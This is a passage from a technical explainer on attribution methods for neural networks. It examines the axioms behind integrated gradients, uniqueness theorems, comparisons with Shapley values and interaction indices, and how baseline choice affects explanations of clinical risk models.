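Completeness is in one respect more demanding than sensitivity, which applies only when a single feature differs from the baseline. A real patient usually differs in many. Suppose either of two abnormal blood tests is enough to raise a model's score from 0 to 1, and a patient has both. A method called *leave-one-out* measures each test's importance by setting it back to normal and recording the change in the score. Each test gets zero because the other one keeps the score at 1. Leave-one-out still satisfies sensitivity, since it gives the right answer whenever only one feature differs, but it violates completeness because the attributions add up to 0 when the score rose by 1.

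Sundararajan and colleagues also say that completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs, that feature must receive the whole difference in the output. This assumes that the unchanged features get zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the assumption holds for integrated gradients and for every other path method whose path is *monotone*, meaning that no feature reverses direction. On such a path, a feature that starts and ends at the same value cannot move, so it gets zero and, by completeness, the feature that did change gets the whole difference.

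A path that doubles back can break the implication. Let a = 1 mean that a patient has an infection and b = 1 that the patient takes a drug that cancels its effect, and let the model be

F(a, b) = a(1 − b)

The baseline is (0, 0) and the patient is (1, 0), so only the infection differs, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Now take a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1):

1. Start the drug while there is no infection. The output stays at 0, so b gets 0.
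2. Add the infection while the drug is present. The output still stays at 0, so a gets 0.
3. Stop the drug. The output rises to 1, so b gets 1.

The attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires, but the infection gets 0 and the drug, which neither patient takes, gets 1. The genotype method avoids such results by keeping each variant between its starting and final values.

Methods without a fixed baseline may not satisfy sensitivity either. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) describes a method whose attributions approximately add up to the change in the network's loss (a measure of its error) along an exploratory path. According to the paper, this doesn't by itself imply sensitivity, because the exploration never produces two inputs that differ in only one feature.

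### Should an explanation ignore how the network computes its answer?

Defenders of propagation rules dispute that only the function matters. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents it as an advantage that these methods use a network's internal structure. According to *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022), these methods treat a prediction as messages passing between units, so the explanation depends on the structure by design. On this view, two networks that compute the same function in different ways may deserve different explanations.

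LRP also takes less computation than integrated gradients because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, rather than one of each for every step. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* says that LRP also avoids gradient shattering, the erratic variation of gradients between nearby inputs, but this depends on the rule used. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), which itself builds on LRP, the basic rule is similar enough to the gradient to produce noisy results in very deep networks.

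LRP can also outperform integrated gradients in tests. You and colleagues hid one word at a time in film reviews and compared the resulting leave-one-out scores with each method's attributions. The correlations were 0.22 and 0.52 for two versions of LRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. They conclude that implementation invariance is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, though they acknowledge that hiding words may give the network unfamiliar inputs.

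The analogy with two doctors is less convincing for networks A and B, which differ only in when they subtract 1. Many differences between equivalent networks are of this kind. For example, image networks often contain batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers. After training, software can merge this step into a neighbouring layer without changing any output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) notes that some LRP rules may still distribute the score differently before and after the merge.

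The usual remedy is *canonization*, which means rewriting the network in a standard form that computes the same function, then applying the rules to that form. Using it means accepting that at least some differences in implementation should not affect the explanation. Canonization also has gaps. For example, merging batch normalisation does not address the order of multiplication in transformers, as You and colleagues point out.

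Another objection is that implementation invariance may rule nothing out. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) calls the axiom "pointless" if it refers to functions rather than algorithms. Lundstrom and colleagues define an attribution method as a rule that takes a function as input. Under that definition, two networks that compute the same function automatically get the same attributions. The axiom can exclude only methods that use the network's internal details.

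The case for implementation invariance seems strong for an auditor who wants to know which patient data drive a risk score, because moving a subtraction changes no patient's score. Someone who wants to know how the network combines those data needs an explanation of its internal units. Integrated gradients doesn't provide one, and neither does a different set of attribution scores for the same inputs.

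### Networks that agree only on real patients

Implementation invariance is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only networks that agree on every input, including inputs that no patient could produce. For example, the earlier two-drug model, x₁x₂, and a second model, x₁x₂², agree on all four possible records, since each drug is coded as 0 or 1. But for a patient on both drugs and a baseline of neither, integrated gradients gives ½ and ½ for the first model and ⅓ and ⅔ for the second. This doesn't violate the axiom, because the models disagree at values such as x₂ = 0.5. No record contains that value, but the line from the baseline to the patient passes through it.

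The axiom also assumes that the rest of the explanation set-up stays the same. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adapts the method to causal relationships between features, states explicitly that the two models are compared under one shared set-up. A change in how a hospital stores its data can break this condition. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that adding a constant to the inputs can alter the attributions from many methods, even when the change has no effect on the model. In the earlier linear score, with a baseline of zero, a 70-year-old's age gets an attribution of 0.08 × 70 = 5.6. If the software instead stores years above 50, and the model's constant term makes up the difference, every prediction stays the same but the attribution for age falls to 0.08 × 20 = 1.6. The paper proposes a further axiom, *input invariance*, to exclude such effects. Here,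 shifting the baseline along with the data would also restore the original result.

Diagnosis codes pose a more serious problem because software computes their attributions from embeddings. Two networks can give the same score for every possible record and still get different attributions if training gave them different embeddings. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* acknowledges that its method therefore fails implementation invariance, and says that all methods that work on embeddings share this limitation. If a hospital retrained such a model, every patient's predicted risk could stay the same while the diagnoses that appeared to explain it changed.

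## Do the axioms single out integrated gradients?

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients is not the only method to satisfy sensitivity and implementation invariance. To single it out, they claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients, which uses the straight-line path, is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. Both claims are false as stated. Later work repaired them by adding axioms, so the case for integrated gradients now depends largely on whether those axioms are worth requiring.

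### Path methods

A *path method* moves from the baseline to the input along a chosen path and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement produces. Let γ(t) be the point reached at time t, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The attribution of feature i is

∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(t)) / ∂xᵢ] × γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i is changing. On a straight line that speed is always xᵢ − xᵢ′, which gives the formula for integrated gradients. Other paths divide the credit differently. The earlier example F(a, b) = 2a + b + ab rises by 6 between (0, 0) and (1, 2):

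| Path | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 3 |
| a first, then b | 2 | 4 |
| b first, then a | 4 | 2 |
| Curve with a = t² and b = 2t | 3.33 | 2.67 |

Every row adds up to 6, because the proof of completeness works for any path. Path methods also satisfy dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, since they use only the slopes of F. So does any average of path methods.

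### A theorem about sharing costs

The claim that no other methods satisfy these axioms comes from economics. Suppose several departments share a service whose cost depends on how much each uses. A cost-sharing method divides the bill. If x lists the departments' demands and F(x) is the cost, their shares are attributions with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients uses the same formula as the Aumann–Shapley method, named after a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley. The method raises all demands from zero in proportion and charges each department, for each unit it uses, its average marginal cost along the way. *Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices* cites an early application to internal telephone billing rates, published in 1978.

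*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) extended the idea from sharing a cost to explaining a change. In its example, a firm's spending on a foreign good is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values and adding the results gives 130.5. The Aumann–Shapley method gives 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86.

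Friedman (2004) proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that cost-sharing methods satisfying additivity (a weaker form of linearity) and dummy are averages of path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this theorem to neural networks, arguing that cost sharing is mathematically the same as attribution with a baseline of zero. In 2011, Sun and Sundararajan had written only that they suspected a similar result would hold for attribution.

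### Costs never fall, but a network's output can

Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. Friedman assumes that the cost never falls when a demand grows and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall when a feature increases, as a risk score does when a protective factor increases, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. This admits methods that Friedman's assumptions exclude.

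Their counterexample is F = ab, with a baseline of (0, 0), an input of (1, 0) and a path that takes a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1):

1. From (0, 0) to (0, 1), b rises while a is 0. The output stays at 0, so b gets 0.
2. From (0, 1) to (1, 1), a rises while b is 1. The output rises to 1, so a gets 1.
3. From (1, 1) to (1, 0), b falls while a is 1. The output falls back to 0, so b gets −1.

The attributions are 1 for a and −1 for b. On a monotone path b stays at 0, so both features would get 0, as they would in an average over monotone paths. Yet the detour satisfies all four axioms. If a and b are the two drugs that do harm only in combination, the patient takes only the first and has the same score as the baseline. Yet the detour attributes a full unit of added risk to the first drug and an equal reduction to the second, which the patient doesn't take.

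The detour is arguably a path method too, since the formal definition from 2017 doesn't require paths to be monotone. On that reading, the counterexample doesn't refute the claim, but Friedman's theorem, which covers only monotone paths, doesn't prove it either. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the claim holds when non-monotone paths are allowed. They also found the same gap in two other uniqueness proofs, both from 2020.

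The original claim still circulates. *Interpretability*, a post defending integrated gradients, builds a further uniqueness argument on Friedman's theorem.

### Symmetry leaves most paths free

The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that in all other cases nothing forces the path to be straight. They constructed paths that are straight when the axiom applies and curved otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give another example, for features between 0 and 1, where the position of feature i at time t is

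xᵢ′ + (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × t^((xᵢ − xᵢ′)²)

For F = ab with a baseline of (0, 0), if both features go to 1, both exponents are 1, so the path is straight and each feature gets ½. If a goes to 1 but b goes only to ½, b's exponent is ¼, so b covers most of its distance early. Then a gets 0.4 and b gets 0.1, whereas integrated gradients gives 0.25 to each. In a patient record, two measurements such as age in years and blood pressure in mmHg seldom have equal values in both the patient and the baseline, so symmetry hardly constrains the path.

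Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and would keep straight lines unless there is a good reason to abandon them. Some researchers think they have such a reason. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line and notes that other paths still satisfy the axioms, except possibly symmetry. *IG2* (2024) also uses a different path and satisfies its own symmetry axiom, which doesn't require the two features to have equal baseline values.

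### Repairing the first step

The first step needs another axiom, which Lundstrom and colleagues call *non-decreasing positivity*. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no feature may get a negative attribution. This rules out the detour, which gave b an attribution of −1 even though ab stays at 0 all the way from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Lundstrom and colleagues prove that averages of monotone path methods, and no other methods, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity. Their proof covers smooth functions, and they extend it, with some technical conditions, to networks with kinks. Sun and Sundararajan had used a similar axiom in 2011, but the 2017 argument left it out.

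This theorem still leaves infinitely many methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe four ways to get from there, or from scratch, to integrated gradients.

### Four ways to reach the straight line

*Affine scale invariance* requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, provided the user converts the model and baseline too. Suppose someone adapts a model to take temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit. Temperature should get the same attribution for a patient at 102.2°F with a baseline of 98.6°F as for the same patient at 39°C with a baseline of 37°C. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom, but the curved path doesn't. If b is recorded in units half as large, the patient's value becomes 1 instead of ½, the path straightens, and the shares change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each.

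Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only method based on a single monotone path that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. Rescaling the features so that each goes from 0 to 1 makes symmetry apply to every pair, so all features must move together. Undoing the rescaling turns their common path into the straight line from the baseline to the input.

*Proportionality* applies to functions that depend only on the sum of the features. It requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the baseline is zero. Suppose a patient takes 1 gram of a drug in one product and 3 grams in another, and a model's score is the amount by which the total dose exceeds 3 grams. The score is 1, and proportionality assigns ¼ of it to the first product and ¾ to the second. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom seems more natural for investors sharing a return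 than for features of a model. Combined with affine scale invariance, it also covers any function of a *weighted* sum. Logistic regression is such a function, which is why the 70-year-old patient's attributions for age and blood pressure had the same ratio, 8 to 3, on the logit and probability scales.

*Symmetric monotonicity* compares slopes across features and across models. If model F never rises more steeply with feature i than model G does with feature j, anywhere between the baseline and the input, then i's attribution in F per unit of change in i can't exceed j's attribution in G per unit of change in j. A feature that hasn't changed gets zero. For example, let F = ab² and G = b³/3, with both features going from 0 to 1. Completeness and dummy give b the whole output of G, ⅓. F's slope in a and G's slope in b are both b², and both features change by 1, so a must also get ⅓ in F. That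 leaves ⅔ for b, the same split that integrated gradients gives.

The last route starts from a rule for *monomials*, which are products of powers such as ab². Each feature's share must be proportional to its power, so for a¹⁰⁰b the shares are 100/101 and 1/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this fair because a is multiplied a hundred times and b once. They add a continuity condition, which requires that as polynomials approximate a function ever more closely, their attributions approach the function's.

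| Requirements | Methods that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | All averages of monotone path methods |
| A single monotone path, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Integrated gradients |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Integrated gradients |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity | Integrated gradients |
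| The rule for monomials, continuity | Integrated gradients |

The proof for the last row covers only *analytic* functions, which have no kinks and match a power series around every point. For these functions, the result in the fourth row holds without non-decreasing positivity.

Only the second row assumes a path, so Sarpong and Commey go too far when they caution that each of these results fixes both the class of methods and the path in advance. The second row's assumption still matters, because without the words "a single" the row would also admit the best-known rival of integrated gradients.

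### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his method in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players. For a prediction, the players are the features. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have the patient's values and all others have baseline values, minus the output at the baseline. With n features, the *Shapley value* of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

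where S runs over all sets of features without i. The second bracket is the change in output when i switches to the patient's value. The first is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in S have switched before i. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average effect over all possible orders of change.

For the 70-year-old patient whose risk was 26.3 percentage points above the reference, averaging the two orders gives 18.9 points to age and 7.4 to blood pressure. Integrated gradients gave 19.1 and 7.2. Sun and Sundararajan explain why the two methods are often close. If each feature changes in many small steps instead of one jump, and the steps of all features come in random order, the typical route follows the straight line more closely as the number of steps grows. They also prove that the methods always agree on a function if and only if it is a sum of single-feature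 terms and products in which no feature has a power above 1. The function 2a + b + ab has this form, and both methods give 3 and 3.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(a, b), the smaller of two values, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line from baseline to input, a is always the smaller value, so the slope for b is zero and integrated gradients gives a the whole output of 1. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be changed. In each order, changing the first feature leaves the output at 0 and the second gets all the credit, so a and b average ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

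Shapley values are also the only attributions that satisfy their axioms. *TopoSHAP* (2026) lists these as efficiency, symmetry, null player and linearity, which sound like the completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity axioms of integrated gradients. Both methods can be unique because their axioms apply to different objects. Shapley's apply to the 2ⁿ outputs v(S), one for each subset S of the n features, while those for integrated gradients apply to the function at every point. For min(a, b) with a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Swapping a and b leaves these outputs unchanged, so Shapley's symmetry axiom requires an equal split. The symmetry axiom of integrated gradients doesn't apply because a and b have different values.

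Sarpong and Commey sketch why only one method satisfies Shapley's axioms. Every game is a weighted sum of simple games, where the players win 1 if everyone in a certain group takes part and 0 otherwise. In each simple game, players outside the group get nothing by the dummy axiom, and those inside split the 1 equally by symmetry and completeness. By linearity, each player's share of the full game is the weighted sum of their shares in the simple games. This short argument doesn't work for functions of continuous features, which is why the theorems about integrated gradients need stronger axioms.

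The same difference explains the results for a¹⁰⁰b. Returning either feature to zero removes the whole output, so Shapley values give each feature half the credit. But when both features are at 1, increasing a by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while increasing b by 1% raises it by only 1%. The 100 to 1 split from integrated gradients is closer to describing the effect of small changes, while the equal split is closer to describing the effect of removing a feature.

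Shapley values have an advantage for yes-or-no data. Integrated gradients gave different attributions for the two-drug models x₁x₂ and x₁x₂², although the models give the same output for every possible record. Shapley values don't depend on how a model behaves between 0 and 1, so they give each drug ½ in both models.

Their main disadvantage is the amount of computation they need. A model with 46 features, like the one for pneumonia, has about 70 trillion combinations to evaluate. Sampling random orders avoids evaluating them all, but each order takes as many runs of the network as there are features, or 10,000 for a small image of 100 by 100 pixels. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 runs. Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that mixtures of baseline and input values may look unlike anything in the training data, although points on a straight line between the baseline and the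 input can have the same defect.

### What does uniqueness buy?

The theorems do rule out some arbitrary choices. An auditor who accepts one of the lists of axioms cannot choose a path because it makes a model look better. But the widely accepted axioms allow a large family of methods, including Shapley values, and each repaired theorem singles out integrated gradients only by adding a less familiar axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn similarly think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and they treat the less familiar axioms as a guide to when integrated gradients is preferable.

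None of the theorems takes account of what the user wants to know. Suppose min(a, b) is a risk score and a doctor asks whether treating the condition measured by b would help. Integrated gradients gives b an attribution of zero, yet lowering b to zero would reduce the score to zero. The attribution satisfies every axiom in the table, but it describes how the score rose along one particular line, not the effect of treatment. Switching to another method in the table would not solve this in general, because the impossibility theorem mentioned earlier covers every complete and linear method.

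### Reporting interactions separately

Some of the disagreement disappears if a method can credit a joint effect to a group of features instead of dividing it between single ones. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each drug ½ in the two-drug model ab and in the average (a + b)/2. The *Shapley–Taylor interaction index*, which Sarpong and Commey describe, extends Shapley values to groups of features. When applied to single features and pairs, it gives the pair 1 and each drug 0 in ab, and the pair 0 and each drug ½ in the average. From these scores, the doctor who could stop only one drug would know which model was in use.

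Janizek (2022) presents *Integrated Hessians* in *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*. The method applies integrated gradients twice, the second time to the attributions from the first. In the model ab with a baseline of (0, 0), the attribution of drug a is ab/2. Applying integrated gradients to ab/2 gives ¼ to a and ¼ to b, and the same happens with the attribution of drug b. The interaction therefore gets ½ in total and each drug alone gets ¼. For (a + b)/2, the interaction gets 0. The method distinguishes the two models, but it still assigns some harm to each drug alone in ab, where neither drug does any harm by itself.

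Interaction methods take more computation and more effort to interpret. Integrated Hessians uses the rate at which slopes change, which is zero almost everywhere in a network made of ReLUs and weighted sums, so Janizek smooths the ReLUs first. With 46 features there are 1,035 pairs, too many for a clinician to read for each patient, so someone has to decide which interactions to show.

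## How much does the result depend on the baseline?

Changing the baseline can change an attribution completely, even when the model and the patient stay the same. The earlier example used the logit F(a, b) = 2a + b + ab and the input (1, 2), where F is 6. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 3. With the baseline (1, 0), a is already at its input value, so it gets 0. The slope for b is 1 + a, which equals 2 along the whole path, and b increases by 2, so b gets 4.

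| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 10 | −4 | 0 |

In each row the attributions sum to 6 minus the output at the baseline, as completeness requires, so checking the sum cannot reveal a badly chosen baseline. The baseline sets how far each feature moves, which is its only effect in a linear model. When features interact, it also sets the other features' values along the path. In the first two rows b moves from 0 to 2, but its attribution is 3 in one and 4 in the other, because the logit is more sensitive to b when a is higher.

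Integrated gradients satisfies the axioms for every baseline, so the axioms don't help in choosing one. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of the method, still describes the choice as a recurring practical problem because different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations.

### A feature that equals its baseline value gets zero

A feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, so with a black baseline, black pixels get no credit. This is a problem if the network is recognising a blackbird, an example suggested by Lundstrom and colleagues. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the effect in a real image network, whose attributions for a photograph of a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. A white baseline would leave out the white parts instead.

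Medical images have the same problem. Air looks black on a chest X-ray, so with a black baseline, the dark pocket of air beside a collapsed lung gets almost no attribution. For patient records, Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of all zeros, a blood sugar of 0 would get an attribution of zero, even though that level would be fatal.

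This behaviour is defensible if black means that nothing is there, because a black pixel should then get no credit. It becomes a problem when a value meant to represent absence also carries information that the model uses.

The blind spot can also hide a feature's effect from an auditor. Suppose a risk model wrongly adds 0.5 to the logit of every patient with public insurance. If the patient and the baseline both have public insurance, insurance gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation doesn't show the error. An auditor who suspects a particular feature therefore needs a baseline that differs from the patient in that feature.

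### Common baselines

Each baseline corresponds to a different question about the prediction, and each has a cost.

| Baseline | Why does the score differ from the score for... | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | an input of zeros? | Zero may be an impossible or dangerous value. |
| Black or white image | a blank image? | Pixels of that colour get nothing. |
| Blurred copy | the same image without its fine detail? | Smooth areas get little credit. |
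| Random noise | an image without any structure? | The result varies with the random draw. |
| Average case | the average patient? | The average may describe nobody. |
| Healthy patient | someone without the disease? | Features that both patients share get nothing. |
| Many real cases | other patients, on average? | It takes more computation, and opposite effects can cancel. |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's score is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions relative to that photograph could reflect the microscope as well as the image under study. A black image and random noise both contain no signal, and the researchers lean towards black because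 it may give cleaner pictures of edges.

A clinical risk model has no obvious signal-free input to use as a baseline, because any combination of age, blood pressure and test results describes a patient with some level of risk. An input with a predicted probability near zero describes an unusually healthy person, while one with a logit of zero describes a patient with a 50% risk, who in most hospitals would be very sick.

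Sturmfels and colleagues tried several image baselines to avoid the blind spot. They first set each baseline pixel to the permitted value farthest from the one in the image, so that no pixel could match. But this baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so it no longer represents absence. A blurred copy of the image removes detail in a way people find natural, but a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes and so gets little credit. A baseline of random noise avoids that bias, though some pixels will match the noise by chance.

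They then compared the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by removing the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the logit fell. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training images did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline scores better when it represents missing pixels the same way the test does. When the researchers instead removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than random attributions. They did not name a best baseline.

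Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that a baseline should be uninformative to the model, whereas researchers usually choose one that looks uninformative to people. A black image, for example, is highly informative to a network that separates black images from white ones. Tan instead searches for the input at which the network's predicted probabilities are as even as possible. On small artificial datasets where the relevant features were known, the baselines that gave the most accurate attributions were close to that input.

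The idea suits a network that chooses among many classes better than a risk model. With only two outcomes, the most even prediction is a risk of 50%, or a logit of 0. The 70-year-old patient from the earlier example had a risk of 31%, or a logit of −0.8, so the attributions would sum to −0.8. They would explain why the patient's risk is below 50%, which is probably not what the doctor asked.

Since no baseline suits every purpose, Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the baseline with any heatmap or ranking. In an audit, reporting results for more than one baseline would also help.

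### Averaging over many baselines

If every baseline has a blind spot, one remedy is to average the attributions from several. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that does this with a black baseline image and a white one. A black pixel then gets half the attribution it would get from the white baseline alone.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use real examples from the training data instead of invented images. They call their method *expected gradients*:

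EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

Here x′ is a randomly chosen training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. With more samples, the result approaches the average of the integrated gradients attributions over all the training examples.

Expected gradients, which averages attributions over many reference patients, differs from using the average patient as a single baseline. Suppose a risk score depends on blood sugar g as F = (g − 5)², so that both low and high levels are dangerous. Half the reference patients have a level of 3 and half a level of 7, so the average is 5. For a patient whose level is also 5, the average-patient baseline gives blood sugar an attribution of 0, which hides the fact that a normal level makes this patient safer than the others. Expected gradients shows this by giving blood sugar an attribution of −4, because the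 patient's score is 0 and every reference patient's score is 4.

In a linear model the two approaches agree, and both still give zero attribution to a feature at its average value. Suppose the score rises steadily with age. For a patient of average age, age gets positive attributions against younger baselines and negative ones against older baselines, and these average to zero.

Completeness also changes slightly. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the attributions sum to F(x) minus the *average prediction* over the reference cases, which generally differs from the prediction for the average case. In the blood sugar example, the average prediction is 4, while the prediction for the average patient is 0. They also show that sensitivity, symmetry and the other axioms have counterparts for averaged baselines, and that the method satisfies them.

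Running integrated gradients with 50 steps for each of 1,000 reference patients would take 50,000 gradients per prediction. Erion and colleagues avoid this by drawing a new reference case and a new α for every gradient. They designed the method partly for training, where one extra gradient per step was enough to steer the network's attributions. Explaining a single prediction takes many more samples. Sturmfels and colleagues found that, as samples were added, the sum of the attributions approached its target more slowly with this method than with a single baseline.

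Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients scored higher on 17 of 18 measures, but by about 7% at most and usually by much less. The paper reports a p-value of 0.00007, calculated by treating the 18 measures as independent trials. But the measures are all variants of one procedure that keeps or removes the features with the highest attributions, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

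The user still has to decide which cases to average over. For a model that predicts kidney failure, patients from a dialysis clinic and patients from a general practice would give very different attributions. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether the method merely postpones the problem, since the user now has to choose a distribution instead of a baseline. For patient records this may still be progress, because doctors understand a comparison with other patients in the same clinic.

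### The constant-shift test

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* demonstrates the effect of adding a constant to the inputs, mentioned earlier, with a network that classifies handwritten digits, which appear in white on a black background. At first the pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. The researchers then subtract 1 from every pixel and change the constants in the network's first layer to compensate. For a unit with weights w and constant b, and a shift m, the new constant is b − w·m. The unit then computes

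w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

which is what it computed before. Both networks therefore make identical predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3%.

Integrated gradients produces different heatmaps for the two networks when the baseline is all zeros, but identical heatmaps when the baseline is black, set to the lowest pixel value in the data. Zero means black in the original format and white in the shifted one, so the all-zero baseline is a black image for one network and a white image for the other. Pixels that match the baseline get no attribution. These are the background pixels in the original format and the strokes of the digit in the shifted one.

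Tan replies that the comparison is unfair because the black baseline moves with the data while the all-zero baseline does not. When Tan shifted the all-zero baseline by the same amount as the images, the heatmap stayed the same. It must do so if the second network satisfies F₂(z) = F₁(z − m) for every z, because that network then has the same slopes on the line from x′ + m to x + m as the first network has on the line from x′ to x, and the distances are equal too. This result is a special case of affine scale invariance, the axiom about changing a feature's units or zero point.

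A black baseline can also fail the test. When the researchers added a pattern of checkered boxes instead of the same number everywhere, the pattern showed up in the heatmaps for both baselines. Tan also reports that moving the baseline did not restore the original heatmap after a cross-shaped shift. Yet the algebra works for any fixed pattern if the second network compensates for it exactly. An image network that applies the same filters and constants at every position cannot compensate for a pattern in this way, which may explain Tan's result.

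If the user treats the baseline as part of the data, the test does not show that integrated gradients is unreliable. In a clinical system, the safe procedure is to specify the baseline in clinical units, such as a systolic pressure of 120 mmHg, and convert it the same way as the patient's record.

### The average patient and the healthy patient

Developers of clinical models often *standardise* each measurement by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. An all-zero baseline then represents a patient with the average value of every feature. Without standardisation, the same zeros would represent a patient whose age and blood pressure are both zero. Readers who are told only that the baseline was zero therefore can't tell which patient it represents.

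The average patient depends on who is in the training data. In an intensive care unit, the average patient is gravely ill, so a new patient's abnormal result can get a negative attribution because it is less abnormal than usual there. The average patient can also be impossible, because if 10% of patients have diabetes, coded as 1, the average diabetes value is 0.1.

A clinician may prefer to compare the patient with a healthy person. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, likewise look for medically meaningful baselines. For the 70-year-old patient with a blood pressure of 150, one such baseline would be another 70-year-old with a pressure of 120. In the earlier linear score, blood pressure still gets 0.6, but age gets 0 instead of 1.6. This may be more useful to a doctor who can treat blood pressure but not age,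 though it would mislead an auditor who wants to know how heavily the model relies on age.

Finding a healthy counterpart is harder for images. A healthy retina from another person has its blood vessels in different places, so the attributions would reflect differences in anatomy as well as signs of disease.

### Missing tests

Patient records have many missing values, and databases often replace them with a number. In the pneumonia data, 9% of patients have a recorded heart rate, and the rest are entered as zero. If the recorded rates averaged 110 beats per minute, the average across all patients would be about 10. Using that average as the baseline would compare every patient with someone close to death.

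If missing test results are filled in with the average value, they become 0 after standardisation, matching the all-zero baseline, so they always get an attribution of zero. This happens even if the network has learned that an exactly average value usually means nobody saw a reason to test the patient.

A better design stores two features for each test. Let m be 1 if the patient had the test and 0 otherwise, and let v measure how abnormal the result was, with 0 for a normal or missing result. Suppose the test adds m(0.5 + v) to the logit, where the 0.5 reflects the fact that doctors order this test for sicker patients. For a patient with m = 1 and v = 2, it adds 2.5. How integrated gradients divides this depends on whether the baseline patient had the test:

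| Baseline | Having the test (m) | Result (v) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Test with a normal result | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The baseline with a normal result suits a doctor who wants to know how much the abnormal value raised the risk. An auditor would want to know that the model also uses the decision to order the test, and of the two, only the baseline without a test shows this. However, that baseline overstates the effect of the order. It attributes 1.5 to having the test, but only 0.5 comes from the order alone. The other 1 is half of the interaction between m and v, since an abnormal result can count only if someone did the test.

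### Sequences of diagnosis codes

A sequence of diagnosis codes has no natural baseline comparable to the normal value of a blood test. The baseline has to be an embedding, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the all-zero embedding they use for text is not a valid input. They argue, however, that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so the all-zero embedding represents a completely unimportant word. This argument may not hold for rare diagnoses, because training seldom updates their embeddings.

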